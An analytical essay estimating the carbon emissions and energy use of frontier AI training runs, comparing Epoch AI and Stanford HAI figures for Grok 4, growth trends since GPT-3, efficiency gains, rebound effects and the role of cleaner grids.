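Newer models are harder to include in this comparison because developers disclose less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models, according to Stanford HAI. Ostrovsky's overview of AI energy use, updated in July 2026, still uses Grok 4 as its example of a training run. Masley's range of 40,000 to 120,000 tonnes for a current frontier model isn't tied to a particular run. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is above that range.

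### Two estimates for Grok 4

Epoch AI starts from 246 million H100-hours, which it inferred from what xAI disclosed about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much larger the Grok 4 run was. The rest is multiplication:

- 246 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts, the H100's maximum power, is 172 gigawatt-hours.
- A factor of 2.03 for the other hardware, such as network switches, brings this to 350.
- A PUE of 1.2 brings it to 420.
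- Average power during training is about three quarters of the peak, which lowers it to 315. Epoch AI publishes this as 310.
- At 0.49 kilograms of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, the figure for natural gas, the run emitted about 154,000 tonnes.

Stanford HAI's estimate is 72,816 tonnes, less than half as much. According to its appendix, Stanford HAI multiplies GPU-hours by the chip's power and the carbon intensity of the region where the developer's team works. For the H100, it substitutes the older A100, which draws up to 400 watts. At that power, 246 million GPU-hours use 98.4 gigawatt-hours, and dividing 72,816 tonnes by this gives exactly 0.74 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Stanford HAI therefore almost certainly used the same GPU-hours as Epoch AI and added nothing for servers or cooling.

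Combining an A100's power with an H100's hours understates the energy, because an A100 needs about three times as long for the same work. The carbon intensity of 0.74 is too high. It is 1.5 times that of natural gas, which appears to have supplied most of the electricity for the run. Epoch AI's energy figure is 3.2 times Stanford HAI's, but Stanford HAI's carbon intensity is 1.5 times Epoch AI's, so the two differences partly cancel. Multiplying the lower energy by the lower intensity would give 48,000 tonnes, and multiplying the higher values would give 233,000.

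Epoch AI's energy figure is more convincing. Elsewhere in the same report, Stanford HAI multiplies the power of the world's AI chips by about 2.5 to get the power of the data centres that house them, which is close to the 2.4 that Epoch AI's two overhead factors give when multiplied. Applying 2.5 to Stanford HAI's 5,184 tonnes for GPT-4 gives about 13,000 tonnes, close to Masley's figure.

The chip-hours are less certain, and both estimates depend on them. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. Epoch's figures for compute and chip-hours imply that the H100s ran at 57% of their peak speed, above the 30–50% it considers typical. xAI may have done some of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which H100s can perform about twice as fast. Otherwise, the run probably took longer or used less compute than Epoch estimates. At 40% of peak speed, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 351 million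 chip-hours and emit about 220,000 tonnes.

### Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4

About five years separate the two models, so the yearly rate is the fifth root of each ratio.

| | Grok 4 relative to GPT-3 | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1,600× | 4.4× |
| Energy | 240× | 3.0× |
| Operational carbon | 280× | 3.1× |
| Compute per unit of energy | 6.6× | 1.46× |
| Carbon per unit of electricity | 1.14× | 1.03× |

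Energy efficiency improved by roughly 45% a year, but compute grew so much faster that energy use still tripled every year. Carbon rose slightly more than energy because gas turbines emit more per kilowatt-hour than the grid that supplied GPT-3. Stanford HAI's figures for both models (588 tonnes for GPT-3) give a 124-fold increase in emissions, or 2.6-fold a year, so emissions rose steeply whichever estimate is used.

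The efficiency gain may be hard to repeat. Faiz and colleagues put utilisation for GPT-3's 10,000 V100s at 19.7%. If Grok 4's chips really achieved 57%, higher utilisation accounts for a factor of 2.9 out of the 6.6, and better hardware for the remaining factor of 2.3, or about 18% a year. Utilisation can't rise by another factor of 2.9, because it can't exceed 100%. If Grok 4's utilisation was only 40%, with correspondingly more chip-hours, the overall gain was closer to 35% a year.

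Developers chose to use 1,600 times as much compute. Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, that increase would cut reducible loss by about 73% if the smaller and larger runs both used the best split of parameters and tokens.

### Where the rise paused

Meta's figures are useful for comparing model generations because they come from one developer and, apparently, one method. Meta's Llama 2 paper, as quoted in a post in the forum thread *Greenhouse gas contributions due to AI adoption*, reported 3.3 million A100-hours and 539 tonnes of emissions for the whole family. At 400 watts per chip, that is 0.41 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the same rate that Meta's Llama 3.1 figures imply. Both totals therefore probably omit much of the servers' energy, and the ratio between them is more reliable than either total.

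Training emissions rose quickly across Meta's Llama models. Wang and colleagues list Meta's disclosures as 291 tonnes for the largest released Llama 2 model and 1,900 tonnes for the largest Llama 3 model. Both have 70 billion parameters, so the 6.5-fold increase came from longer training, not a larger model. Training Llama 3.1 405B emitted 8,930 tonnes, about 31 times as much as training the largest Llama 2 model a year earlier.

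But Llama 3.1 405B may not have used more energy than GPT-4, which came out 16 months earlier. With Epoch AI's allowances for servers, cooling and average power, Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours come to about 39,000 megawatt-hours, against roughly 45,000 for GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B took nearly twice the compute, but newer, more efficient chips seem to have roughly offset the increase, as they would need to for energy use to level off.

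The pause ended with the Grok models. Grok 4 used eight times as many chip-hours as Llama 3.1 405B, and the two counts are directly comparable because both models were trained on H100s. With Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the tonnages in the first table rise 17-fold, but about half of that comes from Epoch AI counting more of the hardware and assuming a dirtier electricity supply than Meta did.

Some capable models also emitted far less than their contemporaries. DeepSeek-V3, released by a Chinese developer in December 2024, matched or surpassed Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute, according to EPRI, and needed only about 3 megawatts of power. Stanford HAI estimates its emissions at 597 tonnes, a fifteenth of what Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B and barely more than GPT-3's. It also lists GLM-130B, a 2022 model with 130 billion parameters, at 301 tonnes. Training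 carbon has therefore risen much more for developers that pursue the largest runs than for others.

### Energy has grown faster than power

People often cite a slower growth rate. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that as of 2025, the power required to train frontier models was doubling every year. Power is the rate at which a run uses electricity, in megawatts, and it determines how large a data centre the developer needs. Carbon depends on energy, which is power multiplied by time, and training runs have been getting longer. The growth rates are related as follows:

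- growth in energy = growth in compute ÷ growth in hardware efficiency
- growth in power = growth in energy ÷ growth in run length

The table applies this to three sets of numbers. The first is an example from EPRI. The second combines Epoch AI's growth rate for compute with its rates for efficiency and run length. The third compares GPT-3 and Grok 4, assuming that xAI trained Grok 4 on 100,000 chips. (EPRI considers it unclear how many were running.)

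| Growth per year | EPRI's example | Epoch AI's trends | GPT-3 to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4× | 5× | 4.4× |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.46× |
| Energy per run | 2.9× | 3.6× | 3.0× |
| Run length | 1.26× | 1.4× | 1.5× |
| Power | 2.3× | 2.6× | 2.0× |

Training GPT-3 took about 15 days on 10,000 chips. Training Grok 4 would have taken about 102 days on 100,000 chips, drawing about 130 megawatts on average. Between the two models, power draw doubled each year while energy use tripled, because the training run was also longer.

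This makes a large difference to projections. If emissions start at 80,000 tonnes per run and double every year, a run will emit 2.6 million tonnes after five years. If they triple every year, as they have on average for the largest runs since GPT-3, it will emit about 19 million.

The 40% figure for yearly improvement in hardware efficiency may also be too high. EPRI takes it from nine widely used AI chips, with a confidence interval of 30% to 60%. Efficiency improved by 26% a year across a broader set of 47 chips sold between 2010 and 2023. Nvidia's B200 does about 62% more arithmetic per watt than the H100, which began shipping two years earlier, or 27% more a year. With compute growing fivefold and efficiency improving by 26% a year, energy per run would quadruple each year.

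### How long a run can usefully last

Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year across 38 frontier language models released since 2020. Runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because methods and chips improve so quickly that a developer could do better by starting later.

A short calculation reproduces the figure. Suppose that a model has to be ready on a fixed date, and that training starts L years before then. A longer run allows more computing, in proportion to L, but it commits the developer to older methods and chips. If these improve at a continuous rate g, the useful computing is proportional to

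L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. Adding the natural logarithms of the two gives g = 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's range is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On current trends, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, though the range for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

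Developers could respond in two ways, with different effects on carbon. They could add chips faster to keep compute growing fivefold a year. Energy per run would then grow as before, and power would have to grow as fast as energy. Or they could accept slower growth in compute. Without the contribution from longer runs, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and if efficiency improved 40% a year, energy per run would grow about 2.6-fold a year.

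### A forecast of 4 to 16 gigawatts

In the white paper, EPRI and Epoch AI expect training runs to lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year. They assume that compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, its average since 2018, and that efficiency improves by 33% a year, or 52% if developers switch to 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI concludes in its summary that power draw will grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, and that the largest individual runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. The largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts, according to Ostrovsky.

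If such a run lasted 200 days, averaged three quarters of its peak power and used electricity of the world's average carbon intensity, it would use 14 to 58 terawatt-hours and emit roughly 6 to 26 million tonnes. Those emissions would be about 40 to 170 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The upper figure is twice Masley's estimate of the emissions from making a year's iPhones.

Data-centre construction has so far kept up with the lower growth rate. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record power capacity at a single data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. However, a large site may not devote all its power to one training run, and developers can spread a run over several sites, as Google DeepMind has done.

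The world's chip supply wouldn't rule out runs on this scale either. Stanford HAI puts global capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, growing 3.3-fold a year. Grok 4's training used about 0.16% of the chip-hours that stock could supply in a year. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year and the stock 3.3-fold, a single run would need about 1.3% of a year's supply after five years.

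Money and local power are tighter constraints. Epoch AI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply this much electricity, and it doubts that the upper end is feasible by 2030. At recent rates of growth, a training cluster could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by then. EPRI considers it almost certain that fourfold growth in compute will end by the 2030s. The forecast also assumes that its inputs are independent, but they may not be. For example, if runs stop getting longer, developers might train with less compute than the trend implies, and power would grow more slowly too.

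### Emissions from 5,227 open models

The largest runs are a small and unusual group. Wang and colleagues studied a much wider one, the 5,227 models downloaded more than 5,000 times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They estimated that training these models had emitted about 60,000 tonnes by August 2025, plus or minus 24,000. That is less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 alone. Among open models, too, a few large runs produce much of the emissions. Wang and colleagues' estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, 8,176 tonnes, equals 14% of the total.

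Emissions from this group also grew about threefold a year. They rose from around 450 tonnes in 2020–21 to more than 40,000 in 2024–25, so about two thirds of the total came from the most recent year. The growth came from more models as well as larger ones, so it doesn't measure the change in emissions per run. Wang and colleagues project only 94,000 tonnes a year in 2035, an increase of about 8% a year. That is close to the growth rate in the International Energy Agency forecast they cite, in which AI data centres' share of world electricity demand rises from 1.3% in 2024 to 3.1% in 2035. But their data up to 2025 show no sign of such a sharp slowdown.

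Their estimates are good enough for a total but rough for individual models. After they removed unreliable and extreme cases, 74% of their estimates for models with published emissions were within a factor of two of the published figure. They estimated 1,010 tonnes for Llama 3 70B, whereas Meta disclosed 1,900.

Wang and colleagues also fitted an equation relating emissions to compute, adjusting for chip type and grid. Emissions rise as compute to the power of 0.83, so ten times the compute goes with 6.8 times the emissions. For the same compute and grid, models trained on H100-type chips emitted about 56% less than those trained on A100-type chips.

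If hardware and utilisation were identical, emissions should rise in proportion to compute (an exponent of 1), because each extra FLOP would take the same energy. Large runs may emit less per FLOP than small ones because their developers have newer and better-managed clusters. Models adapted from existing ones, usually in smaller runs, emitted 64% more per FLOP on average than models trained from scratch. (Wang and colleagues state these rates per 10¹⁸ FLOP, but they must mean 10²¹, since otherwise Llama 3.1 405B would have emitted about 5 million tonnes.) Random errors in the compute figures could also explain part of why the exponent is below 1, since they flatten the fitted line. Either way, the effect is modest, because with an exponent of 0.83, fivefold growth in compute still raises emissions 3.8-fold before any improvement in chips or grids.

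### Why energy doesn't rise with the square of model size

Under the Chinchilla rule, a dense model's compute grows as N², and so does its energy use on the same hardware. Chen, Gao and Zou (2026), in *Green AI Carbon Optimizer*, found a much weaker relation among 26 models with 65 million to 2 trillion parameters:

E = 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ × N^0.878

Here E is training energy in kilowatt-hours. A model ten times as large takes about 7.6 times the energy to train, instead of 100 times. The fit accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of energy, or 76% when tested on models left out of the fit.

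The two exponents differ mainly because developers haven't followed the rule. Before Chinchilla, they enlarged models without adding text. If every model trained on the same number of tokens, compute would grow in proportion to N, giving an exponent of 1. More recently, developers have trained small models on far more text. Llama 3.1 8B processed about 15 trillion tokens, which took more than twice GPT-3's compute for a model with less than a twentieth of its parameters. Such models raise the lower end of the line and flatten it further.

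Mixture-of-experts models such as GLaM do the same at the upper end, because their total parameter counts greatly exaggerate the arithmetic involved.

Hardware also became more efficient while models grew. If model size rises tenfold over three years and efficiency improves by 26% to 40% a year, energy per FLOP falls by a factor of 2.0 to 2.7. That alone would lower the exponent by 0.3 to 0.4.

The data also contain some noise, because where a developer had published emissions but not energy, Chen and colleagues converted them at a flat 500 grams per kilowatt-hour. This badly underestimates energy use on clean grids. By that method, GLaM's 40 tonnes would become 80 megawatt-hours, but Google used 456. Such errors would bias the exponent only if large and small models differed in how likely they were to run on clean electricity.

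The exponent of 0.878 therefore describes the mix of models that developers happened to build and is a poor basis for predicting how much energy the next large model will use. The formula gives about 1,100 megawatt-hours for GPT-3, close to the accepted 1,287. For Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 2,300 megawatt-hours, about a tenth of what the chips alone would have used at their rated power. For Grok 4, which has 3 trillion parameters according to Stanford HAI, it gives 13,000 megawatt-hours, less than a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate.

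## Do better training methods cut carbon or pay for larger runs?

Emissions from the largest training runs roughly tripled each year between GPT-3 and Grok 4, even though researchers kept finding ways to get the same results with less compute. Better methods lower the carbon emitted in reaching a fixed loss, but emissions from the largest runs also depend on how much compute developers buy, and developers can use all the compute they save to train on a larger scale.

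### Lower carbon or lower loss

Suppose that a new training method needs only 1/m as much compute as an old one to reach the same loss. A run with compute C then does as well as an old-style run with m × C, which researchers call its effective compute. With the best split between parameters and tokens and the corrected exponent, the Chinchilla law becomes

L − E = k × (m × C)^(−0.178)

where k is a constant. Operational carbon depends on C but not on m, so a better method reduces a run's emissions only if the developer chooses a smaller C.

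The table applies a method that halves the compute needed (m = 2) to the earlier example run.

| Choice | Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Reducible loss | Operational carbon (tCO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10²⁴ | 1.960 | 0.143 | 445 |
| New method, same loss | 5 × 10²³ | 1.960 | 0.143 | 223 |
| New method, same compute | 10²⁴ | 1.943 | 0.126 | 445 |
| New method, five times the compute | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.912 | 0.095 | 2,225 |

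With the better method, the developer can halve the run's carbon emissions, or keep them the same and cut the reducible loss by 12%. If it follows the frontier trend and uses five times the compute, emissions still rise fivefold.

Fivefold yearly growth in compute already cuts reducible loss by 25% a year. If training methods also became three times as efficient every year, a developer could keep up that pace with only 1.7 times as much compute each year, and better chips would offset most of the increase. A developer that kept increasing compute fivefold would instead cut reducible loss by 38% a year and save no carbon. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that the pace of progress depends on how quickly efficiency doubles as well as on the exponent of the scaling law.

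### How fast methods improve

To measure m, researchers fit a scaling curve to the old method and find how much compute that method would need to match the new method's loss. They then divide that by the compute the new method used. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls this ratio compute efficiency. Beam's developers accept a change only if the gain is reliable across test runs of several sizes.

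Ho and colleagues (2024) studied 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to the review *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). At that rate, compute efficiency rose by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of 2 to 6 times a year. At the central rate, and with no change in chips or grid, a run matching the example's loss would emit 165 tonnes one year later and 23 tonnes three years later.

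Researchers have had trouble finding the innovations behind the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues attribute to the whole period. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments that removed modern components from a small Transformer, one or several at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components cut compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes together cut it by a factor of 7.9 relative to an LSTM, the type of network that the Transformer replaced. Multiplying the individual savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

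The missing gains seem to come from methods that help more in larger runs. The same researchers trained LSTMs and modern Transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extending the trend to larger runs, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and replacing Kaplan's split of parameters and tokens with Chinchilla's contributed another 3.7. Improvements whose benefit doesn't grow with scale contributed the remaining factor of about 2.6, or 9% a year.

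These totals depend on extrapolating from tiny models. They also compare modern runs with LSTM runs of a size that nobody ever trained, so most of the "saved" carbon would never have been emitted.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) found faster progress in small runs when they counted better training text. They combined model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut compute by a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year.

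| Estimate | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 231 published models | 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, all gains accounted for | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, gains that don't depend on scale | 2012–2023 | 1.09× |
| Patel and Han, small runs, models and data | 2019–2025 | 1.9× |

If the gains from new methods depend on scale, a developer that keeps its runs small to save carbon also misses much of the benefit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them, and progress eventually stops if compute stops growing. But it adds that a lasting limit on compute might lead researchers to look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

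Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that companies exaggerate efficiency gains less when they compare each new model with the previous year's methods, as he guesses they do. In his invented example, compute triples in a year and the new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient at the new scale, but would appear 2.5 times as efficient if tested at the previous year's scale. Comparisons across a decade exaggerate the gain much more because compute grew so much over that period.

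Current efficiency gains can be very large. The coding company Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a run that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of its compute. Magic's run used roughly half as much compute as GPT-3. The reduction in compute relative to DeepSeek's methods varied with the test text, from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems. With the example run's chips and grid, Magic's run would have emitted about 70 tonnes, while achieving the same result with DeepSeek's methods would have emitted about 3,500 tonnes.

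Magic then trained with ten times as much compute and plans to keep scaling. If emissions per unit of compute stayed the same, the larger run emitted about 700 tonnes, ten times as much as the earlier one. But it reached a lower loss than DeepSeek's model while emitting a fifth as much. Whether the better methods cut carbon therefore depends on whether the larger run is compared with Magic's earlier run or with DeepSeek's.

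### OpenAI's pretraining losses

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published in November 2026, contains a rare record of loss for frontier models. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. The data cover only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki argues that developers should track perplexity, a measure equivalent to loss, and use it in shared safety standards.

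The evaluation organisation METR fitted a line with one bend to these data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend make the later decline four to ten times as fast as the earlier one, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

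Neither publication shows how much compute or carbon the improvement took. The horizontal axis of OpenAI's chart is time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the data but wishes for the same chart with training FLOP on that axis. The loss formula shows why the missing information matters. If the same law holds for code, with some exponent γ, then

yearly fall in loss = γ × (L − E) × (growth rate of C + growth rate of m)

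where the growth rates are continuous. With steady growth in C and m, loss should fall more slowly each year as L − E shrinks. A fall seven times as fast means that effective compute is growing at least seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale, but the curve can't divide that growth between compute and methods. If effective compute had previously grown by 30% a year, it would now be growing more than sixfold. At one extreme, OpenAI used six times the compute with unchanged methods, and emissions per run rose sixfold before any improvement in chips or electricity. At the other, all the gain came from better methods and emissions didn't change.

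A forum user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI benefited from both better methods and larger runs. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and made several larger runs with compute it already had. This fits the report by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If gw's account is right, OpenAI used its better methods in larger runs rather than to save compute, but only OpenAI could confirm that.

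The size of the acceleration is less certain than its direction. Mowshowitz notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period, which can shift the loss. The choice of code as test material may matter less. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured 19 open reasoning models on code, web pages and other text and got similar results with each kind of text.

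### Training small models on more text

To make models cheaper to run, developers now train frontier models on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, according to Patel and Han. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. That is 1,875 tokens per parameter, or 94 times the rule's 20. The training took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, its reducible loss is about 0.205, of which 0.173 comes from having few parameters and only 0.032 from limited data. A model with 34 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with 645 billion tokens and 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta therefore used about 5.5 times as much compute as necessary for that loss. Its model card reports 420 tonnes for the run, and a compute-optimal run with the same emissions per FLOP would have emitted about 76. (The estimate is rough, since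 the Chinchilla formula becomes less accurate so far from the best split.)

Using the smaller model can offset the carbon from its extra training. Processing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so the smaller model uses 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, compared with 6.8 × 10¹⁰ for the larger one. After about 11 trillion tokens, the compute saved equals the extra compute used in training. After 100 trillion tokens, the saving is almost nine times that amount. Counting only training emissions therefore makes the smaller model look wasteful, even when heavy use means it lowers total emissions.

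### Mixture-of-experts models

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model like GLaM, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. By the 6ND rule, training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If every token had used every parameter, the run would have taken 18 times as much compute.

That 18-fold difference greatly overstates the saving, because a dense model wouldn't need 671 billion parameters to perform as well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses a twofold saving from earlier studies. By that estimate, an equally good dense model would have emitted about 1,200 tonnes on the same chips and grid, against Stanford HAI's estimate of 597 tonnes for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the compute, so most of that tenfold difference would have to come from other improvements and from how Meta chose to train its model.

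The energy saving may also be smaller than the saving in FLOP, because all the parameters still have to fit in the chips' memory and the chips have to send tokens to whichever experts process them. Patel and Han group mixture-of-experts designs with innovations that mainly let developers use more compute. When each token takes less compute, a developer can afford to train a model with trillions of parameters, and may do so.

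### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program grades the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The Chinchilla law leaves this stage out. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divides total compute as

C = 6 × N × T + C_SFT + C_RL

where T is the number of pretraining tokens, C_SFT is the compute for training on worked examples and C_RL is the compute for reinforcement learning. In its experiments, small budgets were best spent mainly on pretraining, but the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget.

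xAI's Grok 4 is an example at the frontier. A commenter in the forum thread *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* judges that its reinforcement learning used almost as much compute as its pretraining. If Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP covers both stages and half went to each, reinforcement learning took 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and emitted about 77,000 of the estimated 154,000 tonnes. The true split could be quite different. Epoch AI puts the previous model, Grok 3, at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so pretraining Grok 4 on that scale and adding nearly as much reinforcement learning would have taken closer to 8 × 10²⁶. Reinforcement learning probably also uses more energy per FLOP, because the model has to write its attempts one token at a time, which tends to leave chips waiting for memory.

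This stage adds carbon but may still be the lower-carbon way to improve a model. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a curve like OpenAI's leaves out both the compute that reinforcement learning takes and the improvement it brings. Ivanov found that open models with the same loss still improved by 6.9 points a year on a broad index of capabilities, 52% of the rate at the open frontier. The methods behind that improvement may have used extra compute, but Ivanov didn't measure how much.

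### The rebound argument

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because efficiency made steam power cheaper. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) apply this idea to AI in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*. They argue that technical efficiency alone can't guarantee less environmental harm, because cheaper computing can lead people to use more of it. How much more they use depends on business incentives, public policy and social norms.

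For training, the argument turns on how strongly developers respond when effective compute becomes cheaper. Suppose a method makes each unit of effective compute m times cheaper, and developers respond by using m^ε times as much of it. The actual compute they buy then changes by a factor of m^(ε−1). For a method that doubles efficiency:

- If ε is 0.5, compute falls by 29%, so developers give back part of the saving.
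- If ε is 1, compute and carbon stay the same.
- If ε is 1.5, compute rises by 41%, as Jevons described.

Several facts fit the argument that better methods lead to larger runs. Developers have increased compute fivefold a year while methods improved two- or threefold, and Magic followed its 50-fold saving with a larger run. Some improvements work only in large runs. But compute could also have grown because of cheaper chips, rivalry between companies and investors' belief in AI. If a threefold gain in efficiency were the only cause of fivefold growth in compute, ε would be about 2.5. The other causes make the true figure lower, perhaps below 1, in which case emissions would have been higher without the better methods.

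Those who expect growth to slow reply that developers can't spend without limit. Patterson and colleagues made this point about Google's budgets, and the IEA expects shortages of chips and grid connections to delay construction. Text is also limited. Under the Chinchilla rule, increasing compute fivefold each year requires about 2.2 times as much text each year, and training small models for longer requires even more. Patel and Han point out that nobody is producing a second body of text as large as the internet. Filtering the existing text more strictly means repeating what remains many times, which works less well than using a larger, lower-quality collection. They didn't test how far text written by AI models could fill the gap.

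These limits could stop compute from growing, but better methods still might not reduce carbon. When chips are scarce, a developer that finishes one run with half the compute can use the spare chips for another run or for experiments. Denain and Wu found that most R&D compute already goes to work other than final runs, so developers are unlikely to run out of uses for it. A shortage of text might also move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which can generate its own training material. Better methods cut total emissions only if developers stop when they reach a target, or if the limit is on energy or carbon itself and developers leave part of it unused.

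A company that wants a model as good as last year's can use better training methods to cut carbon, often by a large amount. The available evidence suggests that frontier developers have instead used most of the gains to build better models, though it doesn't show that the gains caused them to buy more compute.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Developers could separate the effects of compute and methods by publishing the FLOP and energy used for each point on a loss curve, with pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments listed separately. Davidson's test, which uses new methods with the previous year's compute, would also measure the efficiency gain at a fixed scale. If loss fell quickly while total compute stayed level, better methods would be replacing larger runs.

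Estimating the rebound also requires knowing how much compute developers would have bought without the better method. The best evidence would be compute budgets from before and after an unexpected improvement, compared with those of developers that couldn't use it. If the rebound argument is right, developers with the improvement should buy more compute than they had planned. If budgets or chip supply set the limit, purchases should stay on plan and loss should fall faster. The improvement would have saved carbon if a developer's total energy use, including experiments and later runs, fell below plan.

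## Can cleaner electricity offset the growth in compute?

Moving a training run to a very clean grid can cut its operational carbon by about 95% without changing the model or the chips. But a developer can make that move only once, and the electricity used by the largest runs has been tripling every year.

### The same job on different grids

Chen and colleagues calculated the emissions of one small job in cloud regions around the world. Eight A100 chips drawing 400 watts each for 100 hours use 320 kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling and other overheads.

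| Region and provider | Carbon intensity (kg/kWh) | PUE | Emissions (kg CO2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montréal, Google | 0.022 | 1.10 | 7.74 |
| Stockholm, Amazon | 0.040 | 1.10 | 14.08 |
| Oregon, Google | 0.120 | 1.10 | 42.24 |
| Singapore, Amazon | 0.410 | 1.35 | 177.12 |
| Tokyo, Google | 0.510 | 1.13 | 184.42 |
| Sydney, Amazon | 0.680 | 1.25 | 272.00 |

The job emits 35 times as much carbon in Sydney as in Montréal. The grid accounts for a factor of 31 and the less efficient building for the rest. Building efficiency sometimes matters more. Singapore's grid is 20% cleaner than Tokyo's, but its data center's higher PUE cancels nearly all of the advantage. Renewable share alone is a poor guide to choosing a region because it doesn't reflect how much carbon the rest of the supply emits. A developer that relied on it would choose Stockholm and emit 82% more than in Montréal.

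These savings are harder to get for a frontier model. Training Grok 4 took about a million times as much electricity as this job, and few regions have that much clean power to spare. Calculations based on a grid's average emissions can also overstate the saving. If a large new data centre takes hydropower that other customers would have used, they need electricity from somewhere else, perhaps a gas plant.

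So far, companies have reduced carbon emissions only slightly by changing where they build data centres. emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, separated the effect of location from that of total energy use and found that past shifts in location made emissions 4% lower than they would otherwise have been. For 2024 to 2030, emLab attributes about 97% of the projected growth in emissions to higher energy use and the other 3% to a shift towards dirtier grids.

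### How many years of growth a clean grid offsets

Going from the world-average carbon intensity of 0.445 to Montréal's 0.022 is a 20-fold cut. If training energy grows by a factor g each year, a k-fold cut in carbon intensity offsets the growth for

years = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

With energy tripling every year, a 20-fold cut lasts 2.7 years. Even going from Sydney to Montréal, a 35-fold cut, would last only 3.2.

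| Yearly growth in energy | Years offset by a 20-fold cut | Yearly fall in carbon intensity that keeps emissions level |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.7 | 67% |
| 2× | 4.3 | 50% |
| 1.5× | 7.4 | 33% |
| 1.25× | 13 | 20% |
| 1.1× | 31 | 9% |

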